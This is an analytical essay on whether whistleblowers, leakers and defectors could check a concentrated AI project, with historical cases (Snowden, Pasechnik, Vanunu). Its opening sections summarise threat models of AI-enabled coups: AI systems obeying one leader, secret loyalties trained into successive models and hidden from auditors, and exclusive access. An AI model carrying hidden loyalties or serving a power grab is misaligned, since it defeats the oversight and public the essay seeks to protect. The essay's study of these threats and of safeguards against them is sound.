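# Whistleblowers, leakers and defectors as a check on a concentrated AI project

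## Insiders, concentrated AI projects and two kinds of misuse

A concentrated AI project is a company, a state programme or a small set of them that has few people directing it and AI capabilities well ahead of everyone else's. If those people, or the officials above them, used the project's systems for their own ends, their own staff would probably notice first. Insiders are the employees, contractors, government officials and outside evaluators who work within the project and have authorised access to its people, systems or documents. Insiders have often exposed what companies and governments wanted to hide, and some writers on AI policy hope they would do so again if someone tried to take power with very capable AI. But an insider who can take evidence of wrongdoing can often take technical secrets as well, so an arrangement that makes exposure easier may also make theft easier.

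### How AI development could narrow

Few organisations now work at the frontier of AI, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) gives cost as one reason the number might fall further. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says data centres could cost hundreds of billions, while serving one more customer costs little. Industries with that cost structure tend towards monopoly. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), by the computer scientist and company founder Konwinski, puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions. It adds that the universities behind many of the founding ideas can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems any more.

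AI may also speed up AI research. The first project whose AI systems can do the work of the people who build them could improve those systems much faster than its competitors, and a lead of months might become an enormous gap in capability. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said forthcoming models could automate AI research and go on to improve themselves. Wang's company builds such models, though he offered the forecast as a warning.

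A government might also merge the leading AI projects, to keep the technology from terrorists and rival powers or to pool computing power. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the case where the US government takes direct control, and proposes seven safety features for it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues for a similar remedy out of a different fear, that a weapon of mass destruction will be left in the hands of oligarchs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

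Control can also pass to fewer people within a project. Companies already use their AI systems internally, often months before the public sees them, a practice called internal deployment. As systems grow more dangerous, leaders have good reasons to limit which employees may use the strongest ones, and a chief executive or head of state may be able to insist on an exemption. Concern about theft also gives leaders a reason to silo the project, dividing it so that each person knows only what their task requires.

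### Three routes to a seizure of power

Forethought worries that a very small group, or one person, could use such a position to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed accomplices. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but the plotters still needed soldiers who would act and officials who would keep working afterwards. Any of these people could refuse or reveal the plot. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove the need for accomplices.

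**AI workers loyal to one leader.** An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey whoever heads it. This can happen without anyone planning a coup at the time. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and has it follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers answer that these would slow the work. The system will later obey harmful but lawful orders, which could include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model. In another scenario, an army buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and no one settles which takes priority if they conflict.

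A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers could order them to build one into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until a system with the same loyalty was running military equipment. Even early tests by the army would come too late, because the tampering would have happened inside the company, years earlier in development. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it took a great deal of technical work by many people and the deceptions that researchers had managed to train into models were crude. They worried about a time when AI does that work.

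One kind of misuse is **exclusive access**, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems for themselves. This could give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff for political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, while their opponents have much weaker tools. It doesn't require AI to have already been deployed in the army or the civil service.

The routes reinforce one another. In the report's fullest scenario, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, takes advice from a system that no one else can consult, and has loyalty to himself built into everything the army later buys. The report acknowledges that all of this assumes AI well beyond what existed when it was published.

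Most of the remedies they propose do not depend on anyone's courage. These include rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, security that binds even senior executives, and regular disclosure of what a project's systems can do and who is using them. Whistleblower protection comes after these, in a short passage, as a "failsafe measure" that would provide secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation if the other forms of transparency fail. That ranking seems right, but by the time the audits had failed, each of the three routes would have left fewer people inside the project to report anything.

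### Misuse by those in control and misuse by outsiders

These routes all involve misuse by those in control, in which a project's leaders, or the officials above them, use the AI to gain or keep power illegitimately. In misuse by outsiders, criminals, terrorists or rival states do harm after obtaining the AI or the knowledge to build it. Outsiders would especially want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who copies them can run the system.

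Secrecy tends to lower the risk from outsiders because when fewer people hold the weights or understand the methods, a thief has fewer people to bribe, trick or hack. *agi in a vulnerable world*, an older forum post, expresses doubt that large AI organisations could keep software secret from well-resourced thieves, partly because researchers expect openness and a closed laboratory finds it harder to recruit them. If secrecy failed, unsafe AGI were also much easier to build than safe AGI, and individuals could afford enough computing power, a great many people might be able to do catastrophic damage.

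However, the same walls shut out legislators, journalists and competing engineers, who might catch a leader abusing the system. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* illustrates the problem with two scenarios. If a project's leaders hide their plans from the president, a whistleblower could alarm the White House, which might shut the project down. But if the leaders have already told the president that the technology is too dangerous to fall into Chinese hands and asked for his help with security, he will first think that anyone inside who speaks up is a traitor.

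The trade-off is not strict. Secrecy can fail to keep information from a foreign intelligence service and still keep it from a parliament. A project can also widen access without publishing anything. Forethought recommends that several trusted parties, such as auditors, state AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, share access to dangerous capabilities and monitor each other's use of them. It advises most strongly against giving access to a single actor.

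### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had earlier examined a merger of Western projects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they labelled a rough research note. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also temper a race among several. It might not slow the race with China, which could respond by centralising its own work. It would also concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have both the technical skill and the incentive to expose malpractice, and the project would be closer to the government that is supposed to oversee it. Designers could add checks and balances, but later leaders could more easily drop them because they would depend on policy rather than commercial survival.

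They are uncertain whether merging the companies into one project would improve security. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and could draw on the best protection the government has. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and in greater force, and if it grew large enough it could have more people and buildings to guard than the companies it replaced. They think the weights would become harder to steal, but that the motive to steal them would grow. They guess that a merger would do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China.

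Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, and they list the ways they could be wrong. One is security, since several projects with the same capability are only as safe as the most careless of them, and each project adds people who might leak or spy. They answer that the government could impose high standards on every company, but admit that they are not experts on this.

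Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security firm Gladstone AI, are far more worried about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and former special forces operators. The Harrises hold that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that Beijing may at times know more about a company's newest work than Washington does. If that is right, the present arrangement leaves the public's representatives uninformed without keeping spies out. The Harrises therefore argue for preparing a national project with security built in from the start. Outsiders can check only part of their evidence, because much of it is anonymous testimony and the published text has redactions. Still, they cite enough public cases of espionage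 against technology companies to make the general worry hard to dismiss.

Harris and Harris acknowledge that security requires the group in control to stay small, which they call a recipe for the worst kind of corruption. So they ask for several leaders to sign off on major decisions, for overseers who talk directly to the researchers, and for whistleblower protections with a duty to report. Supporters and critics of a national project thus want some of the same safeguards. But one of the protections that Harris and Harris request is for researchers who bring unwelcome assessments to the project's own leadership. That protection would do nothing against a bad leader, though it would help a good leader who has bad managers.

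None of this makes a single project inevitable. Forethought's note points out that rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily just one, because two projects can split the market and both survive if revenues exceed twice the cost of training. Antitrust law also works against a single project, and a government can get involved by contracting with several companies. The number of projects matters for insiders too, because a rival with systems of similar strength has the expertise to judge an insider's claim. If a single project is far ahead of the rest, there may be no one outside it who can.

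### Whistleblower, leaker, defector and spy

Officials and companies use these four words loosely, often to praise or condemn. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the insider discloses, to whom, with what authority, and for what purpose.

| | What they disclose | To whom | With what authority | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | What they believe is wrongdoing or serious danger | Someone who could act on it | With or without permission | Usually to have it examined or stopped |
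| Leaker | Protected information of any kind | Anyone not entitled to it | None | Any, from conscience to spite |
| Defector | Knowledge or documents they take along | Often the public or another state | None that the organisation would recognise | Usually to escape or oppose the organisation |
| Spy | Whatever is useful to a rival | A rival organisation or state, in secret | None | The rival's use |

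The categories overlap. A whistleblower who takes classified files to a newspaper is also a leaker. The four questions do not quite cover the defector, who differs from the others by breaking with the organisation and getting beyond its reach. Edward Snowden, the American contractor who gave surveillance files to journalists in 2013, arguably fits three of the four descriptions.

An insider with the same document can be a whistleblower, a leaker, a defector or a spy, depending on what she does with it and why. In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company finds a memo in which the chief executive orders a secret loyalty for the next model, with an appendix on how to hide it from auditors. If she gives the memo to a legislative committee with the power to investigate, she is a whistleblower. If she sends it to a gossip site because the company passed her over for promotion, and doesn't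 much care what it proves, she is a leaker. If she takes it abroad and speaks from a country that will not send her back, she is a defector. If she stays in her job and secretly photographs the pages for a competitor, she is a spy. The competitor would be mainly interested in the appendix, which the committee and the gossip site would also receive.

The law uses the narrower idea of a protected disclosure, one for which an employer may not retaliate. Many alarming disclosures don't qualify. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary American whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of law. They recall the 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained in 2024 that the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection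 Act, would also cover security weaknesses and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, if the insider reasonably believes what they report. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The argument for insiders as a check

The hope that insiders will restrain a concentrated AI project rests on five premises:

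1. Someone inside knows about the misuse.
2. That person is willing to speak.
3. They can pass the information on at an acceptable cost to security.
4. Outsiders believe it and act in time.
5. Leaders foresee all this and hold back.

If any of the first four premises fails, exposure does not stop a misuse already under way. The last premise depends instead on what leaders expect. A leader who overestimates the chance of exposure may hold back even if nobody would have talked, while one who has quietly made sure that nobody knows has little reason to hold back.

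Some evidence suggests that staff know things the public does not. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* relays an Axios report, reportedly based on more than two dozen sources, in which employees of both companies worry about models the public has not seen. They also fear that executives will put profit before safety. Their talking to a reporter is also some evidence that insiders are willing to speak out. But these worries are about how dangerous a model is, which many colleagues share and can discuss with each other, whereas a secret loyalty might be known to only three people, each of whom had agreed to it.

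The chance that someone speaks out depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 5% chance of speaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks is then about 92% if 50 people know (1 − 0.95^50) and about 14% if three do. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a leader who wants silence does better to reduce the number of people who know than to frighten them all.

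It is harder to observe whether leaders do hold back, since abandoned plans leave few traces. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who argues for more outside pressure on AI companies, thinks the restraint is real. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he says such pressure has a good record partly because companies fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He is an advocate making a broad claim, but the mechanism is plausible. It requires no law or leak, though it works only as long as the company needs those people.

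## What Snowden, Pasechnik and Vanunu revealed, and what followed

The cases of three insiders in secret state programmes provide a first test of these premises. Edward Snowden gave journalists files on American surveillance in 2013. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre, told a London newspaper in 1986 how his country made its bombs. Each man knew something his government was hiding and disclosed it, and experts believed him. Two and a half years after Snowden's disclosures, the United States ended one of the programmes he had exposed. The Soviet government denied Pasechnik's account until the Soviet Union collapsed, and Israel's nuclear policy did not visibly change after Vanunu's disclosure.

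### Snowden and the phone records

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Medine (2014), chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency, described the programme's history to Congress in *Statement of David Medine*. Until early 2006 the NSA relied on presidential orders renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's requests in secret, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

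Analysts searched the database starting from a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. They could retrieve the records of every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each number had been in contact with 100 others and none of the contacts overlapped, a single seed would lead to about a million numbers.

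Many people knew something about this. In a 2009 draft report that Snowden later leaked, the NSA Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, counted 3,033 people cleared for the wider surveillance programme between October 2001 and January 2007. The phone records were one part of that programme. The total included 1,936 people at the NSA, 467 at the FBI, 460 at the CIA, 60 in Congress and 14 at the surveillance court.

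If each of these people had had an independent 5% chance of speaking out, silence would have been practically impossible. A chance of one in 3,000 fits what happened better. At that rate, there is roughly a 64% chance that at least one of 3,033 people speaks out, but less than a 2% chance if only 50 people know. This is only a rough guide, since people did talk to reporters earlier. As the surveillance researcher Sanchez recounts, the New York Times revealed in 2005 that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants. USA Today described a huge database of phone records the following year, but the government did not confirm it, and the public had no document proving it existed.

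Clearance did not mean that a person could judge whether the programme was lawful. Most of the NSA's operational staff were not allowed to see the president's order. When the agency's own inspector general asked to read the Justice Department's legal opinion, the vice president's counsel refused. The inspector general called the secrecy about the legal reasoning "odd", but he and the agency's lawyers maintained that it did not stop them from overseeing the work. An earlier internal investigation, however, had named the restricted access as a main cause of two early violations of the order. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, recalled that no member of Congress he briefed ever told him to stop. Many of the 3,033 may have kept quiet because they saw nothing to report.

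Snowden was a contractor who looked after computer systems at an NSA site in Hawaii, which gave him wide access to files. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), he began mass downloads in the summer of 2012. He used automated tools to copy whole internal websites, searched colleagues' network drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it, but accepted his explanation. In December 2012 he wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a false name. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, and on 5 June The Guardian published its first article, about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which had gone on for more than eleven years. Later articles described PRISM, through which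 the NSA obtained foreigners' emails and other messages from American internet companies.

### What Drake and Binney had achieved through official channels

Other NSA staff had tried the official route a decade earlier. William Binney, a mathematician with more than thirty years at the agency, retired in October 2001 after learning that it was monitoring Americans with parts of a system he had designed. In 2002 he, two retired colleagues and a staff member of the House Intelligence Committee asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate Trailblazer, an expensive NSA data project that they thought wasteful and ineffective. Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the agency, gave the investigators evidence. The inspector general's report, finished in 2004, upheld much of the complaint, and the NSA later abandoned Trailblazer. But the report dealt with wasted money, not the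 surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department kept it secret. By Drake's account, when he raised the surveillance, an NSA lawyer told him that the White House had approved everything.

In 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of the wiretapping story searched the homes of Binney, Drake and the others. Drake was not that source, though he had talked to a Baltimore Sun reporter about waste at the agency. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. They dropped all ten the next year, when he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a computer. They never charged Binney. Going through official channels had helped to end a wasteful project, but it did nothing to stop the phone records programme.

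Snowden has pointed to Drake's treatment to explain why he went to journalists. The House committee rejected this explanation. It found no evidence for his claim that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials, and argued that he could have come to the committee under a 1998 law, anonymously if he feared retribution. It conceded that the law did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, but thought a Defense Department regulation would have helped protect him.

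Hayden had briefed the leaders of both congressional intelligence committees on the surveillance programme as early as October 2001. An insider who reported the phone-records collection to those committees would have been describing something their leaders had known about for years and had allowed to continue. Going to the committees can still be useful, because their membership changes and a complaint can force a reluctant committee to look again. But Snowden's best argument for going outside official channels is probably that the committees' leaders already knew, rather than that they would have punished him.

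### What the courts and Congress changed

Publication informed people who had not known about the surveillance. Thirteen senators asked Medine's board to investigate and to report in public. The board's oversight had existed mainly on paper. Congress had made it an independent agency in 2007, but its five members were not all at work until May 2013, days before the first article appeared. In August 2013 a judge of the surveillance court explained for the first time why the court thought the phone records programme lawful, seven years after the court first approved it.

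The board concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis. It gave four reasons:

- When the NSA collected the records, they had no connection to any specific FBI investigation.
- Calling potentially every American's phone records "relevant" to an investigation stretched the word beyond any limit.
- The statute covered records that a company already had, not a fresh supply every day.
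- It allowed the FBI to obtain records for its investigations, and did not authorise the NSA to collect anything.

The board found no bad faith or misconduct by officials. According to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, three of the five members supported the report's conclusions. They could not identify any investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

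The leaked documents also helped get a case into court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the NSA had intercepted their communications. The Guardian's first article contained a secret court order to Verizon, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer. The ACLU sued, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit (2015), disagreed with the lower court and held that it could review the programme and that Section 215 did not authorise it.

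The ruling came at a helpful time, during a debate about renewing Section 215. The provision would expire on 1 June 2015 unless Congress acted (Congressional Research Service, *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*, 2015). On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection after a 180-day transition. Phone companies would keep the records, and the agency would need a court's approval to get those connected to particular numbers. When the ACLU asked for an immediate halt, the judges refused because Congress had now authorised the collection until 29 November. They also declined to decide whether the collection violated the Constitution (Lawfare, 2015).

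In 2020 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, found in *United States v. Moalin* that the phone records programme had violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and might have violated the Constitution too. The defendants were Somali immigrants whom a jury had convicted of sending or conspiring to send $10,900 to support a terrorist organisation. The court upheld their convictions because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial. Setzer (2020), in *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules*, noted that the programme had officially ended in 2015.

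PRISM, by contrast, still had its legal basis in 2026, when Congress passed a short-term extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy* (2026) put the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. Agencies can also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with these targets, and officials can search for those messages without specific court approval. Lawmakers from both parties have tried for almost two decades to change that. Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) cited a court order that found repeated FBI violations of its own search standards, including searches related to the racial justice protests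 of 2020.

Congress extended the Section 702 surveillance authority twice in April 2026, first for ten days and then for 45. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension before a recess, and Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the authority was likely to expire. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) described a dispute about what a lapse would mean. The dispute was partly about surveillance that Snowden had revealed thirteen years earlier and that Congress had let continue.

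Snowden's disclosures therefore stopped one programme, and probably would not have without documents good enough for a court. But the government gave up a programme for which the board's majority could find no concrete success, and kept the one that intelligence officials valued more. Exposure may be weakest against the powers that a government, or the head of a company, most wants to keep.

### The dispute over what Snowden's leak cost

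The House Intelligence Committee called Snowden's leak the largest and most damaging public release of secret information in the history of American intelligence. It said he removed about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence work with no bearing on anyone's privacy. It wrote that the United States had lost sources of intelligence that had saved American lives, and that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage and would eventually spend billions. In its published highlights, the committee cited a Defense Department review that identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight concerned military capabilities, and American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had that information. The committee also said Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow. Snowden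 insists that he has not shared the full collection with anyone.

Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who received NSA files from Snowden, replied to the committee's summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. Some of his corrections are minor but bear on how careful the committee was. It had accused Snowden of inventing a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the test report and gave the diploma's number. He also challenged the count of 1.5 million documents. The head of one intelligence agency had only assumed that Snowden took everything he could reach, and the head of the NSA had referred to "what he touched, what he may have downloaded."

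Gellman accepted that the leak did some damage but thought it did much more good. He also disputed what should count as damage. After he and a colleague reported that the NSA was breaking into the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, those companies and others began encrypting the links. The NSA now has to approach the companies openly, with a legal demand. This could reasonably count as a lost source to an intelligence officer or as a reform to a critic of the agency.

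Both sides have weaknesses. Gellman acknowledged that he had a stake in the story. The committee's staff relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's co-workers, and interviewed neither the co-workers nor Snowden. The intelligence agencies had assessed only a small part of the files. The Defense Department reviewed them all, but its aim was to establish the greatest possible damage, and redactions cover most of the specific examples. It is reasonable to conclude that the harm was serious, but no outsider can say how large it was.

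The committee's point about how many documents Snowden took is harder to answer. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one per cent of the documents that officials believed he had removed, and the first article on the phone records needed only one court order. Much of the harm to security seems to have come from material he did not need to expose the programme. Other people were harmed too, including a colleague who had given Snowden credentials, lost a security clearance and resigned.

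### Pasechnik and the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them. From the mid-1970s it built Biopreparat, a research organisation with a civilian cover. Pasechnik directed one of its four major research institutes, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the programme's history. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* put the staff at several thousand scientists and technicians, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Far fewer people knew the overall plan. Leaders of the Communist Party and the military made the main decisions, and Biopreparat's scientists learned about some of them only because military colleagues accidentally mentioned them at work or while relaxing together.

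Before Pasechnik defected, Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a germ weapons programme but had little idea of its scale. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military laboratory. The Spectator (1993) recalled that the CIA blamed weapons research and the Kremlin denied it. Soviet officials attributed the deaths to tainted meat, which some respected Western scientists found plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He later led the study that traced the outbreak to the laboratory. Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, credited Pasechnik with providing the first glimpse of Biopreparat's network of laboratories.

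Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris in October 1989 and asked for asylum. Intelligence officers flew him to England and debriefed him for years. He brought chiefly his own knowledge, including an account of work on genetically engineered pathogens. Britain quietly passed his information to the United States. By the time he defected, Biopreparat had been at work for about fifteen years.

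*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to reconstruct how officials responded to Pasechnik's defection. They realised how much he could reveal and disagreed about what to do. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had claimed. A deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording the next day, and officials continued the cover-up even though Pasechnik had already spoken.

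The Western response was private and rather slow. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the programme when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. They had much else to discuss, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position at home. The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day a senior party official sent Gorbachev a memo that gave a very selective and misleading account of the programme. A few days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed a paper to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in the back of a limousine. Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev in June. In August Shevardnadze told Baker, from a prepared text, "We have no biological weapons."

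Long negotiations led to the first British and American visits in January 1991, and the visitors came away more suspicious. The following year Ken Alibek, the programme's second most senior scientist, defected to the United States and confirmed what Pasechnik had told the British. Two senior insiders who had left separately were harder to dismiss than one. Russia admitted the programme only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Boris Yeltsin had become president. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) records that, when Russia admitted it, it also gave an assurance that the work had already ended.

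Outsiders have never been able to confirm that assurance. Several military laboratories have not admitted foreign inspectors, and since 2021 the State Department has assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* also describes worries about the security of Russia's pathogen collections and about former Soviet weapons scientists taking their skills elsewhere.

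Western governments had a good reason for secrecy, since a public account of how to engineer pathogens could have helped others make such weapons. Pasechnik's information went mainly to governments that could use it without publishing it, but this meant that his disclosure put no public pressure on Moscow. British readers did not see his name until January 1993. Britain and the United States wanted the programme to end, but they also wanted Gorbachev to survive and Germany to unite peacefully, and they decided how hard to press Moscow. Pasechnik had given up control over that decision when he gave them the information. The collapse of the Soviet state probably did more to expose the programme than any of the diplomatic protests.

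### Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy Israelis call *amimut*, usually translated as "opacity". The historian Avner Cohen discusses its origins in *Avner Cohen's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project). From 1977, Vanunu worked at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in an underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. There is no public count of the people who knew what the plant did, but the centre dismissed about 180 workers, including Vanunu, in one round of cuts in 1985. He had already smuggled in a camera and taken about 60 photographs.

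The Sunday Times published Vanunu's account on 5 October 1986 in *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986). The newspaper had questioned him for four weeks and asked nuclear scientists to look for mistakes. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, interviewed him and found his testimony "totally convincing". Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, studied the photographs and a transcript and reached a similar view. The rates Vanunu quoted for the flow of material through the plant implied about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. The scientists calculated that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. Hounam reported that the plant had been operating for more than twenty years.

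Israel's possession of nuclear weapons was not much of a secret before Vanunu's revelations. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cited a poll from ten years earlier in which 62% of Israelis were convinced that their country had the bomb and only 4% thought it was nuclear-free. The National Security Archive points to a 1974 American intelligence estimate that had already confirmed it. According to Hersh, in *The Samson Option*, senior American officials had shared, approved and at times deliberately ignored the secret since the 1950s. According to *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an article from the period, Vanunu's revelations were the first to come from a source whom readers could identify, though they were not entirely new. He also gave readers a detailed idea of how large and advanced the arsenal was.

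Israeli agents abducted Vanunu from Rome at about the time his revelations were published. Segula's *October 5 1986* records that a closed court convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. He spent more than eleven of those years in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities restricted his speech and movement, and according to Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle Blower*, they have frequently rearrested him for breaking the restrictions.

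Israel kept its policy of opacity through all of this. Weiss (2018) writes that the United States had reportedly promised in writing not to press Israel to give up its arsenal or sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in return for Israel's silence and some restraint in nuclear development. If so, the foreign government with the most influence over Israel had agreed not to use that influence on either point.

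Some Israelis reject the idea that Vanunu exposed any wrongdoing. Jerusalem Center's *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* argues that a democratically elected government had chosen the policy, that Israel had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had not signed it, and that Vanunu broke the terms of his employment and sold information to journalists. The treaty argument is strong, and it helps explain why nothing changed. American judges could compare the phone records programme with a statute, and the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention it was violating, but Vanunu could point to no comparable rule that Israel had broken. The democracy argument is weaker, because opacity made it difficult for Israeli voters to debate the arsenal in any detail.

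### Why the outcomes differed

| | Snowden | Pasechnik | Vanunu |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people knew | 3,033 with clearance for the wider programme by early 2007 | Several thousand staff, few of whom knew the whole | No public count |
| How long the secret had held | More than 11 years, with partial leaks | About 15 years | About 20 years, though many suspected it |
| What he took | Up to 1.5 million documents, by a disputed count | Chiefly his own knowledge | His own knowledge and about 60 photographs |
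| Whom he told | Journalists | British intelligence | A newspaper |
| What changed | Bulk collection of phone records ended in 2015, and PRISM continued | Private protests and some visits, then an admission after the Soviet collapse | No known change of policy |
| What it cost | Large but unverified harm to intelligence, and exile | Exile, with little known harm beyond the Soviet state's loss of secrecy | A long imprisonment, with little known harm to Israel's security |

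In each case the conduct had gone on for more than a decade before the insider exposed it. An outside check that takes ten or twenty years can still correct a long-running policy, but it would be of little use against a group that needed only months to seize power.

Whether some institution had both the power and the will to act explains the results better than the number of people who knew or the quality of the evidence. Snowden's documents reached a court that could rule against the government and a Congress that had to vote by a fixed date. Pasechnik's evidence reached two governments that wanted the Soviet programme to stop but could not enter its laboratories without Soviet consent. Vanunu's evidence was at least as good as Pasechnik's, and experts examined it before publication, but the United States, which could have put pressure on Israel, preferred not to.

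Exposure can make people want to act, as well as inform those who already do. Few members of Congress were pressing to end the phone records programme before Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, and many voted to end it two years later. But exposure cannot easily give people the power to act. If the leaders of an AI project had already taken control of the courts or the army, even perfect evidence might not help.

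The cases also differ from an AI coup in what the participants thought they were doing. American officials believed they were preventing terrorism, and many Israelis regarded the bomb as their last protection against hostile neighbours. Staff might be quicker to speak out against a leader who was plainly trying to take over the country, but a careful leader would presumably describe the plan to them as national security.

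### What three known cases cannot show

All three cases are famous because the secret came out. We don't know how many comparable secrets never did, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often insiders expose misconduct. Three exposures would suggest that insiders are a fairly reliable check if governments had run five comparable programmes, but an unreliable one if they had run five hundred.

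The known cases also probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose that many programmes begin in the same year and that each has a 5% chance of exposure every year, so that a secret lasts twenty years on average. After twenty years, about 64% of the programmes would have been exposed, and their secrets would have lasted only about nine years on average. A historian who studied only those programmes would get a figure less than half the true one, because the programmes that stayed secret longest would be missing. Secrets may therefore usually last longer than the eleven, fifteen and twenty years in these cases suggest.

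Because the list is drawn from famous cases, it also favours insiders who got a hearing. Binney and Drake are well known largely because of the searches, the prosecution and Snowden's later leak. Someone who complained to an inspector general, received a polite reply and went back to work would probably leave no public trace. The list could also understate insiders' influence, since it leaves out any plans that leaders dropped for fear of exposure.

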